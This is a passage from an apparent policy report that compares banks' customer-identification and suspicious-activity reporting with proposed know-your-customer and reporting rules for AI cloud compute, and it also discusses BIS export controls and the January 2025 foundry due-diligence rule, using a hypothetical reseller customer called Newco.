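5. Keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.
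6. Certify the program to Commerce every year and state how many foreign customers remain unverified.

Commerce's proposal was lighter than the bank rule in some respects. It left out national identification numbers, which Commerce thought unduly burdensome to verify, and it required records to be kept for less than the five years banks must keep theirs. It was stricter on timing, because it required verification before an account opened, while a bank may finish verifying a customer afterward.

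American resellers counted as providers and would have needed their own programs, though they could adopt their supplier's. A foreign reseller also needed a program, and the American provider had to make sure it had one. If Commerce asked for the reseller's written program, the provider had ten days to hand it over. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a failing program, it had to end the relationship within 30 days. The American provider would therefore have supervised companies in other countries, roughly as a US bank does with a foreign bank that holds an account with it. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers did not count as US providers.

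The part about AI training instead required a provider to report within 15 days if it knew that a foreign person was using its service to train a sufficiently large and dangerous model. "Knowledge" included being aware that this was highly probable and deliberately looking away. The report would name the customer and its owners and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's arrangements for protecting the model's weights. Commerce left the technical threshold to later rules but gave examples. In one, an American company that invested in a foreign start-up partly with credits for its own cloud had to report if it had reason to believe that the start-up would use them for a covered model.

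Providers could also apply for an exemption from the customer identification rules by running an approved programme against abuse. They would list warning signs of hacking, watch for them and respond, for example by suspending the account. Commerce would also consider whether a provider cooperated voluntarily with investigators and joined other providers in sharing data. This exemption makes sense for hacking, since an account's activity may reveal more than the name on it. It is less suitable for AI, because the large providers, which have most of the chips, are the most likely to run an approved programme and could then stop identifying foreign customers in the standard way. They would still have to report large training runs, but would have weaker records of who was behind them.

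### What the industry objected to

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, argued that providers cannot identify foreign customers without checking everyone. Anyone on the internet might be abroad, and a provider that guesses wrong faces heavy fines. Commerce largely conceded this, since the first step in its own text applied to all customers. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, suggested limiting the requirement to customers from countries of concern, but a provider would still have to work out which customers those were.

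The coalition also complained that the definition of IaaS was too loose. The definition covered services on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined", a term Commerce did not explain. Commerce thought it included content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers. The coalition feared that a broad reading could cover blogging platforms. This criticism seems fair, since the rule was partly meant for AI and could have been limited to rentals of powerful chips.

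Commerce estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and, by the coalition's account, cost $39. The coalition contrasted this with a 2022 survey in which banks reported that a customer review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews, and a bank's full review covers much more than identity. Still, 20 minutes is implausibly short for checking a company with several layers of foreign owners. Commerce put the total annual cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million, a wide range because it did not know how many resellers there were. Its low estimate assumed 25 affected firms, and its high estimate added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't rent out computing power.

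The most serious objection was that the checks would not work. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security had concluded in September 2023 that such identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. According to Voci, hackers lie about who they are, or break into a legitimate customer's account and look like an American business. They also use prepaid cards and abandon their servers quickly. He also rejected the comparison with banking, because banks have worldwide standards for verifying identity and foreign cloud companies generally don't verify it.

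This argument is persuasive about hacking. A hacker may need one cheap server for an afternoon, so a false name only has to hold up for that long. A company that wants hundreds of AI chips for two months has to pay millions of dollars, keep the account open and probably talk to a salesperson. It can still hide its owner, but it can't easily use a throwaway identity. The committee was not asked about such customers, and Commerce weakened its case by covering hacking and AI in the same rule. The Chamber was right to want separate rules. The argument about worldwide standards is also weaker than it looks, because the company-formation firms in *Global Shell Games* were subject to worldwide standards, and nearly half of those that replied failed to follow them.

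The proposal stalled. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the training reports, but not his own 2021 order. AGORA still listed the rule as proposed but not enacted in a March 2025 copy of the text. Customer checks have since returned through export law. In October 2026, WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies planning data centres, recommended know-your-customer checks on tenants and cloud customers as part of export-control compliance, using BIS's red flags for advanced chips. A provider that follows this advice will look for customers who might cause it to break export law, but has no particular reason to keep uniform records on the rest.

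### India's rules

In April 2022, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued customer-record rules for cloud providers as part of wider directions on security incidents. The rules also cover data centres, companies that rent out virtual servers, and virtual private network (VPN) services, which hide a user's internet address. All of these companies must record each customer's name, address and contact numbers, the dates of the rental, the internet addresses the customer uses, its "ownership pattern" and its purpose in hiring the service. They must keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

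This list covers identity, ownership and purpose, which is more than Commerce asked for. The directions call for validated names, addresses and contact numbers, but they don't say that ownership or purpose must be validated. They also don't set the percentage stake at which an owner counts. A provider can therefore comply by recording whatever a customer says about its owners and plans. That record may help investigators later, especially if they can show that the customer lied, but it won't do much to stop a careful customer at the start.

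The most visible effect was on VPN companies, whose customers pay for anonymity. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India in 2022. ExpressVPN kept offering Indian internet addresses from machines in Singapore and Britain, so its customers noticed little difference. The episode is only a partial guide to AI cloud providers, because AI data centres are much harder to move than VPN servers and most of their customers don't expect to be anonymous. But it suggests that the first companies to leave will be those whose customers most want to avoid identification. There is little public evidence on whether the records have helped Indian investigators.

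### A new company that rents through a reseller

Suppose Newco, a company formed in Singapore three weeks ago, wants to rent 500 H100s for 60 days from a small reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which rents its capacity from a large American provider. A Chinese company on the Entity List owns 40 percent of Newco, and three of the Chinese company's employees own 20 percent each. A director who lives in Singapore signs the contract.

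Newco's identity is easy to verify because it has a genuine certificate of incorporation and a genuine director with a passport. Its owners are harder to identify, because no individual directly holds the 25 percent that the ownership test requires. If the largest shareholder of the Chinese company owns half of it, he indirectly owns only 20 percent of Newco. A bank that applied only the legal minimum would therefore record just the director's name.

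If Newco were buying the chips, the affiliates rule would not automatically cover it even if BIS reinstated the rule, because the listed company's stake is below 50 percent. The stake would still be a red flag that the seller would have to investigate. The seller might then discover that the three employees hold their shares on their employer's behalf, in which case the listed company really owns all of Newco. Under the current test, Newco is a separate company that is on no list.

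Under Commerce's proposal, the American provider would have known even less, because its customer is the reseller. It would have had a copy of the reseller's procedures, but the reseller would have kept its file on Newco in Kuala Lumpur. The provider would have learned Newco's name if the reseller had reported a large training run. But 500 H100s running at top speed for 60 days would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly an eighth of the usual estimate for training GPT-4 and far below the 10²⁶ FLOP at which the Biden order required developers to report their own runs.

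Newco is most likely to be found out when it pays. At Amazon's mid-2026 rate of $5.19 per chip-hour, the rental would cost about $3.7 million, and a three-week-old company must have got that money from somebody. As a standard extra check, banks ask risky customers for bank statements and the origin of their funds. Here, that check would probably lead to the Chinese company faster than any share register. Commerce's proposal included the "means and source of payment" among the details to collect, but a card or account number in Newco's own name would apparently have been enough.

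The reseller is in the best position to ask who the customer is and who owns it, but it has the least incentive because it might lose its biggest order of the year. A stricter rule could follow the treatment of nested bank accounts and require the reseller to give the American provider the names of the customer and its owners for any rental above a set size. Resellers would strongly oppose this because the provider also sells directly to similar customers, so they would be giving their client list to a competitor.

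## Reporting suspicious activity

If the reseller in Kuala Lumpur asked where Newco's money came from and found the answer suspicious, the identity rules would at most require it to turn Newco away. It would not have to tell anyone, and Newco could try another reseller. Banks must report their suspicions to the government, and since 1996 American banks have used the suspicious activity report (SAR) to do so.

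### Reports and records

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction makes no sense for that customer and has no apparent lawful explanation. Suspicion is a low standard, which *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) places above intuition but below proof.

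A cash report, by contrast, depends only on size, so a bank files one on a restaurant's large cash deposit even if it suspects nothing. An inspector can easily check whether a bank follows such a rule, but a launderer who knows the limit can stay below it. Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that lawmakers left "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers can't plan around the definition and banks have to keep learning how laundering works. But the vagueness often leaves banks unsure whether they have to report a transaction.

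A government can also leave the information with the bank and ask for it once it has a suspect. In the United States, investigators of terrorism or money laundering can ask the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports, to send a name to financial institutions across the country. The institutions then search their records for it. According to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), FinCEN sent out 1,065 requests that year, covering 6,883 people and organisations, and received 64,259 positive responses.

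### One report from alert to investigation

Suppose a bakery with one shop receives $900,000 in three weeks from a trading company abroad and sends most of it on to a cryptocurrency exchange. The bank's monitoring software compares this with the bakery's usual business and raises an alert. An analyst looks at the account and finds no obvious explanation, so she opens a case and asks the owner what the payments are for. He says he is buying ovens for a friend, but he has no invoices. The bank's compliance staff decide to report him.

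A bank has 30 days from detecting the relevant facts to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, as Mondaq's *FinCEN and banking regulators issue new FAQs on suspicious activity reports* explains. The report gives names, dates, amounts and a written account of what looked wrong. If the payments continue, the bank can file a follow-up report after each further 90 days. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed banks in 2024 and found that a SAR took 21.4 hours on average. That was ten times FinCEN's estimate, which, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, left out much of the work of reviewing alerts and building a case.

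Federal law protects the bank from a lawsuit by the baker over the report, even if he is innocent. Takáts mentions that a bank once wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate. The bank doesn't automatically have to stop the payments. The legal protection covers civil suits over the disclosure, and prosecutors can still charge a bank that knowingly moves criminal money, though a bank that has filed a report can more easily argue that it hid nothing. Experts overstated the protection in a complaint that BuzzFeed News reported in 2020, after an investigation that drew on many leaked SARs. They said banks could flag a transaction, process it and profit from it while being "all but immunized from prosecution".

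The bank must not tell the baker about the report. FinCEN and four banking regulators say in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) that a warning could ruin an investigation, discourage banks from filing or put their staff in danger. The bank may still discuss the underlying facts. It can ask about the source of the money, refuse a payment because it suspects fraud, or tell the baker that it is closing the account. The baker may guess that a report exists, but the bank can't confirm it. As Pavlidis and colleagues note, people have trouble contesting a suspicion they can't see, and the software behind an alert may be too complex even for the bank to explain.

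Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered banks and other financial institutions share information with each other to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. More than 7,200 institutions have registered, but only about 65,500 suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, or 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned such sharing.

The finished report goes into FinCEN's database, which 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. It may go unread at first. A year later, a tax investigator looking into the trading company might search for its name and find the bakery. Reports more often become useful this way than by starting a case. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6 percent of the criminal cases opened by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a main subject who appeared in at least one bank filing, but only 11.7 percent began with a filing, which was a SAR nine times out of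 ten.

### How many reports get used

In fiscal year 2025, financial firms filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million SARs, up from 4.3 million SARs three years earlier. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of the data. Most came from a few federal agencies that have integrated the data into their own systems, so the total is a poor measure of how many reports people read. FinCEN reported that 38.8 percent of the FBI's active complex financial crime investigations had links to SARs or cash reports, compared with 15.1 percent of its active international terrorism investigations, but a link doesn't mean the report helped. In FinCEN's user survey, 91 percent of respondents who query the data found it valuable, but FinCEN warned that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the results.

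The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran a better survey. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) sampled 5,257 staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72 percent had used bank filings in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Staff most often found the filings useful for identifying new suspects or expanding an existing case. This is good evidence that investigators value the database as a whole, but it doesn't show what share of the reports is worth filing.

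GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that the agencies using these reports largely don't record whether a report contributed to a case, so FinCEN can't give banks full feedback. Congress had ordered the Justice Department to produce annual figures on how often reports led to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department contacted supplied them for its first annual report. The second had more statistics. For cash reports, there is a count of how many were opened. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4 percent of those filed from 2014 to 2023.

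In *Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey, 19 large banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts and filing 640,000 SARs in 2017, or one SAR for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The banks had also rated some 2.4 million customers as high-risk, and a median of about 6 percent of these were the subject of a SAR. The institute wants lighter rules and has reason to publish low numbers. The 4 percent figure also excludes reports that investigators used without needing to contact the bank, so the true rate of use is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much.

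*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reaches a harsher conclusion. It compares all the bank filings of fiscal year 2025 with an estimate of the IRS investigations that began with one. The comparison is unfair because three quarters of the filings were cash reports, the IRS is one agency among hundreds, and the 275 appears to count only the cases that began with a SAR. Anthony's better argument is that if the filings mostly help after the police already have a suspect, the police could get the same information from the bank with a warrant. He recounts that a former FinCEN director was delighted to hear that the FBI used the data, until he learned that the FBI valued it for looking up suspects' names and addresses.

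With a warrant, the police could recover the baker's transfers, but not the analyst's suspicion unless she had written it down. They would also have to know which of several thousand banks to ask. A central database helps with both problems, although in the more serious cases the police can find the account by sending a request to all banks at once.

### The crying-wolf model

Takáts suggests why banks might file too many reports. In his model, a bank and a government deal with a single transfer.

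1. A customer makes a transfer, which may or may not be money laundering.
2. The bank monitors the transfer and gets an imperfect signal. The transfer looks either suspicious or normal.
3. The bank decides whether to report. A report conveys only that the bank reported, and nothing about how suspicious the transfer looked.
4. The government sees whether there is a report and decides how hard to investigate.
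5. If the government proves laundering and the bank didn't report the transfer, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

Suppose, for illustration, that one transfer in 100 is laundering and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time. If the bank reports only transfers that look suspicious, about one report in 12 concerns real laundering, compared with one in 100 if it picked transfers at random. Among the transfers that look normal, about one in 890 is laundering.

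Now suppose that filing a report costs $1,000 and that the government would uncover an unreported case of laundering 10 percent of the time. If the fine is $1 million, staying silent about a normal-looking transfer costs the bank an expected $112 (the fine, times one in 890, times 10 percent). The bank won't spend $1,000 to avoid that. If the fine is $20 million, the expected cost is over $2,200, and the bank does better by reporting. The switch comes at a fine of about $8.9 million. In general, the bank reports everything once the fine exceeds

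*c* / (*β*₀ × *I*₀),

where *c* is the cost of a report, *β*₀ is the chance that a normal-looking transfer is laundering, and *I*₀ is the chance that the government would uncover it without a report. Once the bank reports everything, only one report in 100 concerns laundering, exactly as if the bank had reported nothing. Takáts calls the resulting pattern an "information Laffer curve". As fines rise from zero, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started.

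Takáts proposes lower fines, a period of immunity for banks with a good reporting record, and a fee for each report, so that banks pay for some of the investigators' time they waste. His model also implies that fines should fall when the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder anyway, which already raises the bank's risk of being caught failing to report. He therefore thought that raising fines after the attacks of September 2001 was an understandable mistake.

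American data from the period fit the model only loosely. SARs from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while prosecutions with laundering as the main charge peaked in 1999. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, regardless of suspicion. However, the prosecution data covered only eight years, and the FBI moved many agents to counterterrorism after 2001, which could have reduced prosecutions whatever the banks did.

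Italian banks, however, filed more suspicious transaction reports after on-site inspections, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found this by comparing inspected banks, before and after the inspection, with banks that had no inspection. The finding doesn't refute Takáts, because in his model pressure improves reporting up to a point, and the Italian banks may not have reached it. But it does show that a rise in reports isn't enough to conclude that banks are crying wolf.

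The assumption about what a report conveys is also too strict. A real suspicious activity report includes the analyst's account, and investigators search the database by name instead of reading reports in order of arrival. Even a million useless reports hardly hinder a search for one trading company, but they make it much harder to discover crimes that nobody has noticed yet, and discovering those is the main reason for asking banks to report suspicions.

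### Results, costs and the American reforms

Ronald Pol made the best-known criticism of the whole system in 2020, when he argued that anti-money-laundering (AML) rules might be the world's least effective policy experiment. He estimated that they affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover from criminals.

There are good replies to this. First, the amount of laundered money is a guess. Takáts cites an FBI range of $600 billion to $1.5 trillion a year worldwide, and a percentage of such a number can't be precise. The criminologists Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that the data were too poor to evaluate AML rules, which undermines claims that the rules fail as much as claims that they succeed. Recovered money is also a narrow measure, because a report can help convict a trafficker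 who has already spent the proceeds. And the rules may deter crime by making it less profitable. Launderers charge their clients 5 to 15 percent, according to research that Takáts cites, and criminals presumably wouldn't pay that if they could use a bank. Some of that fee reflects the risk of arrest for other reasons, so it doesn't measure the effect of AML rules alone. Pol is probably right that very little criminal money is recovered, but he hasn't shown that the rules do almost nothing.

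Costs are better documented, though not well. The figure American lawmakers cite, $59 billion a year (Orrick, 2026), comes from a 2023 study for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software. The 19 large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent $2.4 billion and employed over 14,000 people on AML compliance in 2017. At that level of spending, the rest of the financial sector would have to account for nearly all of the $59 billion. GAO looked at 11 banks and found direct costs in 2018 of between $14,000 and $21 million. These were about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and under 1 percent at the three largest. On average, identity checks made up 29 percent of the cost, and reports of suspicious and other activity made up 28 percent.

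The United States is now loosening the rules. In October 2025, regulators confirmed that a bank need not document a decision not to file a SAR. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader reform. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) describes it as a shift from process to measurable effectiveness that keeps the basic structure. The Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July for the banks it supervises. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and worry less about isolated ones. This is close to what Takáts recommended, since a bank that expects no punishment for a single missed case has less reason to report everything. But rewarding effectiveness requires a way to measure it, and GAO found that the agencies using the reports mostly don't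 record whether the reports helped.

The proposal didn't raise the dollar thresholds for reporting, and lawmakers said they were "deeply disappointed" in a letter published by the House Financial Services Committee (2026). A Senate bill from October 2025 would raise the main SAR threshold from $5,000 to $10,000, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). FinCEN's director told Congress in July 2026 that the Treasury might act on thresholds itself, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). Higher thresholds would reduce cash reports much more than SARs. FinCEN calculated for GAO that doubling both thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65 percent in 2018 and SARs by 21 percent.

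Ownership checks are getting lighter too. In August 2026 FinCEN made permanent American companies' exemption from the federal ownership register. In November it proposed a rule confirming that banks need not identify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). Anyone who wants cloud providers to copy the banks' rules should therefore be clear about which year's rules they mean.

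### What would make a training run suspicious

When a bank suspects a customer, it usually suspects that the money came from a crime such as fraud or drug dealing. A cloud provider could suspect a customer of hiding a Chinese owner, paying with stolen money or preparing a cyberattack. But training a large AI model is lawful in itself, so a provider could hardly suspect a customer of "training a dangerous model" unless the law defined what that meant.

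Egan and Heim proposed dealing with this by having the government write the high-risk profiles and the Commerce Department run the scheme. A profile might describe a new company that rents thousands of chips, has no products or known researchers, and pays through an unrelated firm abroad. Another might describe a customer that says it renders films but keeps all its chips running together for two months, as a training run would. Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, start-ups that haven't announced themselves are new, secretive and often funded from abroad. Commerce's 2024 proposal avoided most of the need to judge what is suspicious, because it would have required reports on foreign customers' training runs whether or not anything looked wrong, which makes them closer to cash reports than to SARs.

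The government would also need people who could understand the reports. Under the 2024 proposal, the reports would have gone to Commerce, which has export investigators but would have needed AI specialists to interpret them. Giving 464 agencies access, as FinCEN does, would be reckless, because the reports would reveal which companies were training large models, on what chips and with what security, and rivals and foreign spies would want that information. But agencies without direct access may not ask for reports that would help them. GAO found that few local police forces without direct access to FinCEN's database ever requested a search. A small team at Commerce with a duty to pass relevant reports to the FBI and the intelligence agencies seems a reasonable compromise.

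### The base-rate problem

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that cloud providers have 10,000 large customers, of whom 10 are illicit. A monitoring system catches 90 percent of the illicit customers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the lawful ones. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit customers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
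| Lawful customers | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All customers | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 509 alerts (1.8 percent) are correct. A provider that cut off every customer it flagged would cut off more than 50 lawful customers for each illicit one.

With 1,000 customers, one of them illicit, the share of correct alerts would still be 1.8 percent, but a provider with few customers can have people review every alert. At the 21.4 hours that banks report for a SAR, 509 cases would take about 10,900 hours, or roughly six people working for a year. The 19 banks in the 2017 survey had 16 million alerts. A careful second check that was as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes would leave 8 illicit customers and 25 lawful ones, so about a quarter of the remaining suspicions would be right. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a secretive start-up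 would look suspicious in both checks.

The percentage of flagged customers who are illicit rises if the government watches only the very largest rentals and illicit customers are more common there. Suppose that 500 customers rent enough chips to train an advanced model and five of them are illicit. The same system would flag about 29 customers, of whom four or five, or about 15 percent, would be illicit. But nobody would be watching the other five illicit customers, who rent less.

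With only 500 customers, providers could report every one, suspicious or not, and a small office could read all the reports. Excessive reporting would then do little harm, because the government would no longer depend on providers to pick out the important cases. A requirement to report suspicions makes more sense for the thousands of medium-sized customers below that level. For them, nobody could know in advance whether the system catches 90 percent, because very few cases of illicit AI training through the cloud are publicly known. Banks, by contrast, can learn what laundering looks like from decades of convictions.

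Anthony's case for warrants is stronger for cloud computing than for banking, because investigators could request records from a handful of large providers more easily than from thousands of banks. The case fails when the government needs to act before the work is finished. Newco's rental lasts 60 days, so a provider that took the 30 days allowed for a SAR would report it halfway through at the earliest. If an investigator found the report a year later, Newco would already have copied its model and left.

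## Export licences and what an exporter must know

An exporter has to make its decision before the goods leave the country, whereas a suspicious activity report usually reaches the government after the money has moved.

### How an exporter decides

Suppose an American distributor has an order for a server with eight H100s. Under BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the distributor has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how the recipient will use it.

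The distributor first looks the item up in a list of controlled goods, software and technology. The H100 falls under entry 3A090.a, which covers data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, as well as some slower chips with high performance for their area. Most commercial products aren't on the list, and companies can export them to most countries without a licence.

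A list-based control depends on the item and its destination. The distributor can ship the server to a British university without a licence, but needs one to ship it to Shenzhen, even if the buyer is a children's hospital.

An end-user control depends on who receives the item. An exporter usually needs a licence to send even an office printer to a company on the Entity List, though other companies nearby can import the same printer without one. For advanced chips, the recipient's parent company matters too. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips are going. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes confusion about whether this requirement still applied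 after May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era rule on AI chips. A year later, BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied.

An end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with the item. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) put AI chips on the control list and expanded the controls on items for supercomputers and chip factories. An exporter could therefore need a licence for a fairly ordinary processor if it knew the buyer would put the chip in a Chinese supercomputer.

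If the distributor needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which consults other departments, such as Defense and State. BIS can refuse, approve or approve with conditions. Some conditions make the buyer an intermediary that must screen its own users. Under a policy published in the Federal Register in January 2026, BIS may license certain AI chips for China if the recipient runs "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The same policy caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to American customers. BIS can easily check the cap from sales figures, but to check the KYC procedures it would need detailed knowledge of what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

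### What counts as knowledge

An exporter can find a chip's speed on the data sheet and its destination on the order form, but has no similar document showing what the buyer plans to do with it. Most end-use controls therefore apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use.

The EAR define knowledge broadly. An exporter has actual knowledge if the buyer writes that the server is for designing missiles. It also has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded facts it already had, such as a delivery address at a missile institute. BIS can also infer it if the exporter wilfully avoided learning facts, for example if a sales manager told staff not to open the buyer's project description. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. Ordinary carelessness is not supposed to be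 enough, although the definition also applies to the phrase "reason to know", which seems to describe something close to carelessness.

An exporter can generally believe its customer until something looks wrong, whereas a bank must keep checking accounts even without a reason for concern.

The EAR also impose strict liability, which is harsher than either standard because it makes a firm responsible for a violation regardless of what it knew. If the distributor misreads the data sheet and ships a controlled chip to Shenzhen without a licence, BIS can impose a civil penalty even though the mistake was honest. A federal appeals court upheld this approach in 1993, in *Iran Air v. Kugelman*. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

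A single sale can involve two standards. The exporter bears the risk of being wrong about the chip, but is responsible for the buyer's plans only if it knew about them. It therefore has good reason to learn as much as possible about the chip, but less reason to ask about the buyer's plans, because each extra question might lead to an answer that loses it the sale. The rule against wilful blindness limits this incentive to stay ignorant, but BIS has to show that the exporter avoided the facts on purpose.

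### Red flags and letters from BIS

BIS publishes its own "know your customer" guidance as part of the EAR. It advises exporters to:

1. Look for red flags in the information that normally comes with an order.
2. If there are any, ask about the use, the user and the destination.
3. Avoid "self-blinding", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing their plans.
4. Make sure employees pass on what they notice, because BIS can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's.
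5. Reassess the whole order after the inquiry. If the concern remains, drop the sale or take it to BIS.

If there are no red flags and no specific rule requires more, the guidance imposes "no affirmative duty" to check what the customer says.

One of BIS's red flags is a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, such as high-tech equipment ordered by a small bakery. Other red flags are a customer who has little business history, won't discuss the intended use, offers cash for something that buyers normally finance, or turns down routine installation and training. A freight company as the final destination is also a red flag, because freight companies only pass goods on. In May 2025 BIS added red flags specific to AI chips, such as a buyer who can't confirm that its data centre has enough power and cooling to run them.

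Cloud providers could use only some of these signs. Newco, the three-week-old Singaporean company from the earlier example, has almost no business history, and its reseller should ask why it needs 500 chips. But a remote customer receives no delivery and needs no installation, so a cloud provider would lack several of the best clues available in physical trade.

Red flags also don't help when only the government has the relevant information, perhaps from intelligence. BIS can then send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for particular exports. The company can't then argue that it didn't know. In August 2022, for example, the US government informed Nvidia that it needed a licence to send A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, several weeks before BIS published general controls on such chips.

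These letters are quick and can be narrow, and BIS doesn't have to publish its evidence. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so the customer may go to a competitor. A government could send similar letters about a suspicious customer to all the large cloud providers at once, which would be more practical than writing to every small reseller.

### When BIS stopped trusting the customer's word

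A foundry, such as TSMC, makes chips for companies that design them but have no factory. In October 2024, analysts who took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List, found a chip made by TSMC, which Huawei could not lawfully have ordered. The chip matched one that TSMC had made for a Chinese design company, Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

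BIS had already tried to help foundries spot such orders in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One of the new red flags, number 19, covered products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. A foundry that received an order for such a product was supposed to doubt any claim by the customer that the product was unrestricted.

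BIS (2025) explained in its foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 why this had not been enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were fast enough to need a licence, and foundries had no guidance on those. A customer could order a chip just under the limit and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts sometimes barred foundries from analysing a customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file. BIS had also seen persistent attempts to get around the controls through shell companies.

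The new rule reversed the starting point. It covers practically all modern logic chips, which are those made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or anything finer. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip, so the exporter must either get a licence or overcome the presumption. There were three ways to do so:

1. The designer is "approved" or "authorised". BIS initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia and Apple but also Boeing. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, have no ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information that it reports to BIS every quarter.
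2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging companies does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The foundry estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre by the chip's area. At 100 million per square millimetre, a chip reaches the 30 billion limit at 300 square millimetres. The estimate is crude, but a designer can't lower it by misdescribing the chip. One of the rule's best features is that it uses measures the companies handling the chip can verify, as BIS said it wanted.

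The rule also added a KYC form for authorised designers. The foundry checks whether the designer is a genuine business, screens it against government lists and looks for anything unusual, such as a party that seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" on the form counts as a red flag. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make restricted chips, while there are many more designers. Heim and colleagues made much the same argument for using cloud providers as intermediaries.

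### What the chip industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for nearly all of the American industry's revenue, asked BIS for several exemptions in *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025). One was for chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for training AI. But a packaging company can combine several small chips into a large one, which was one of BIS's reasons for the rule. The association partly anticipated this problem by offering to exclude from the exemption any chips that come with high-bandwidth memory or a similar fast connection, but the foundry would still have to know what the packager was planning.

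The association had a stronger case on prototypes. Several designers often share one silicon wafer to test prototypes, and each receives a few hundred chips, far too few for serious AI work. The association suggested that if BIS wanted some control, it could limit the exemption to 600 unpackaged chips or ten wafers per customer in each production run. It also asked BIS to exempt chips that a foundry makes only to test its own equipment. Both requests seem reasonable, since neither kind of chip gives a Chinese AI developer much computing power.

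Another objection was that a foundry needed the packaging company's attestation before sending it the chips, so in practice the packager would be attesting to a plan for a product it had not yet seen. BIS had replaced the designer's unverified word with a promise from a company it had vetted, which is an improvement, but not the direct measurement the rule seemed to offer.

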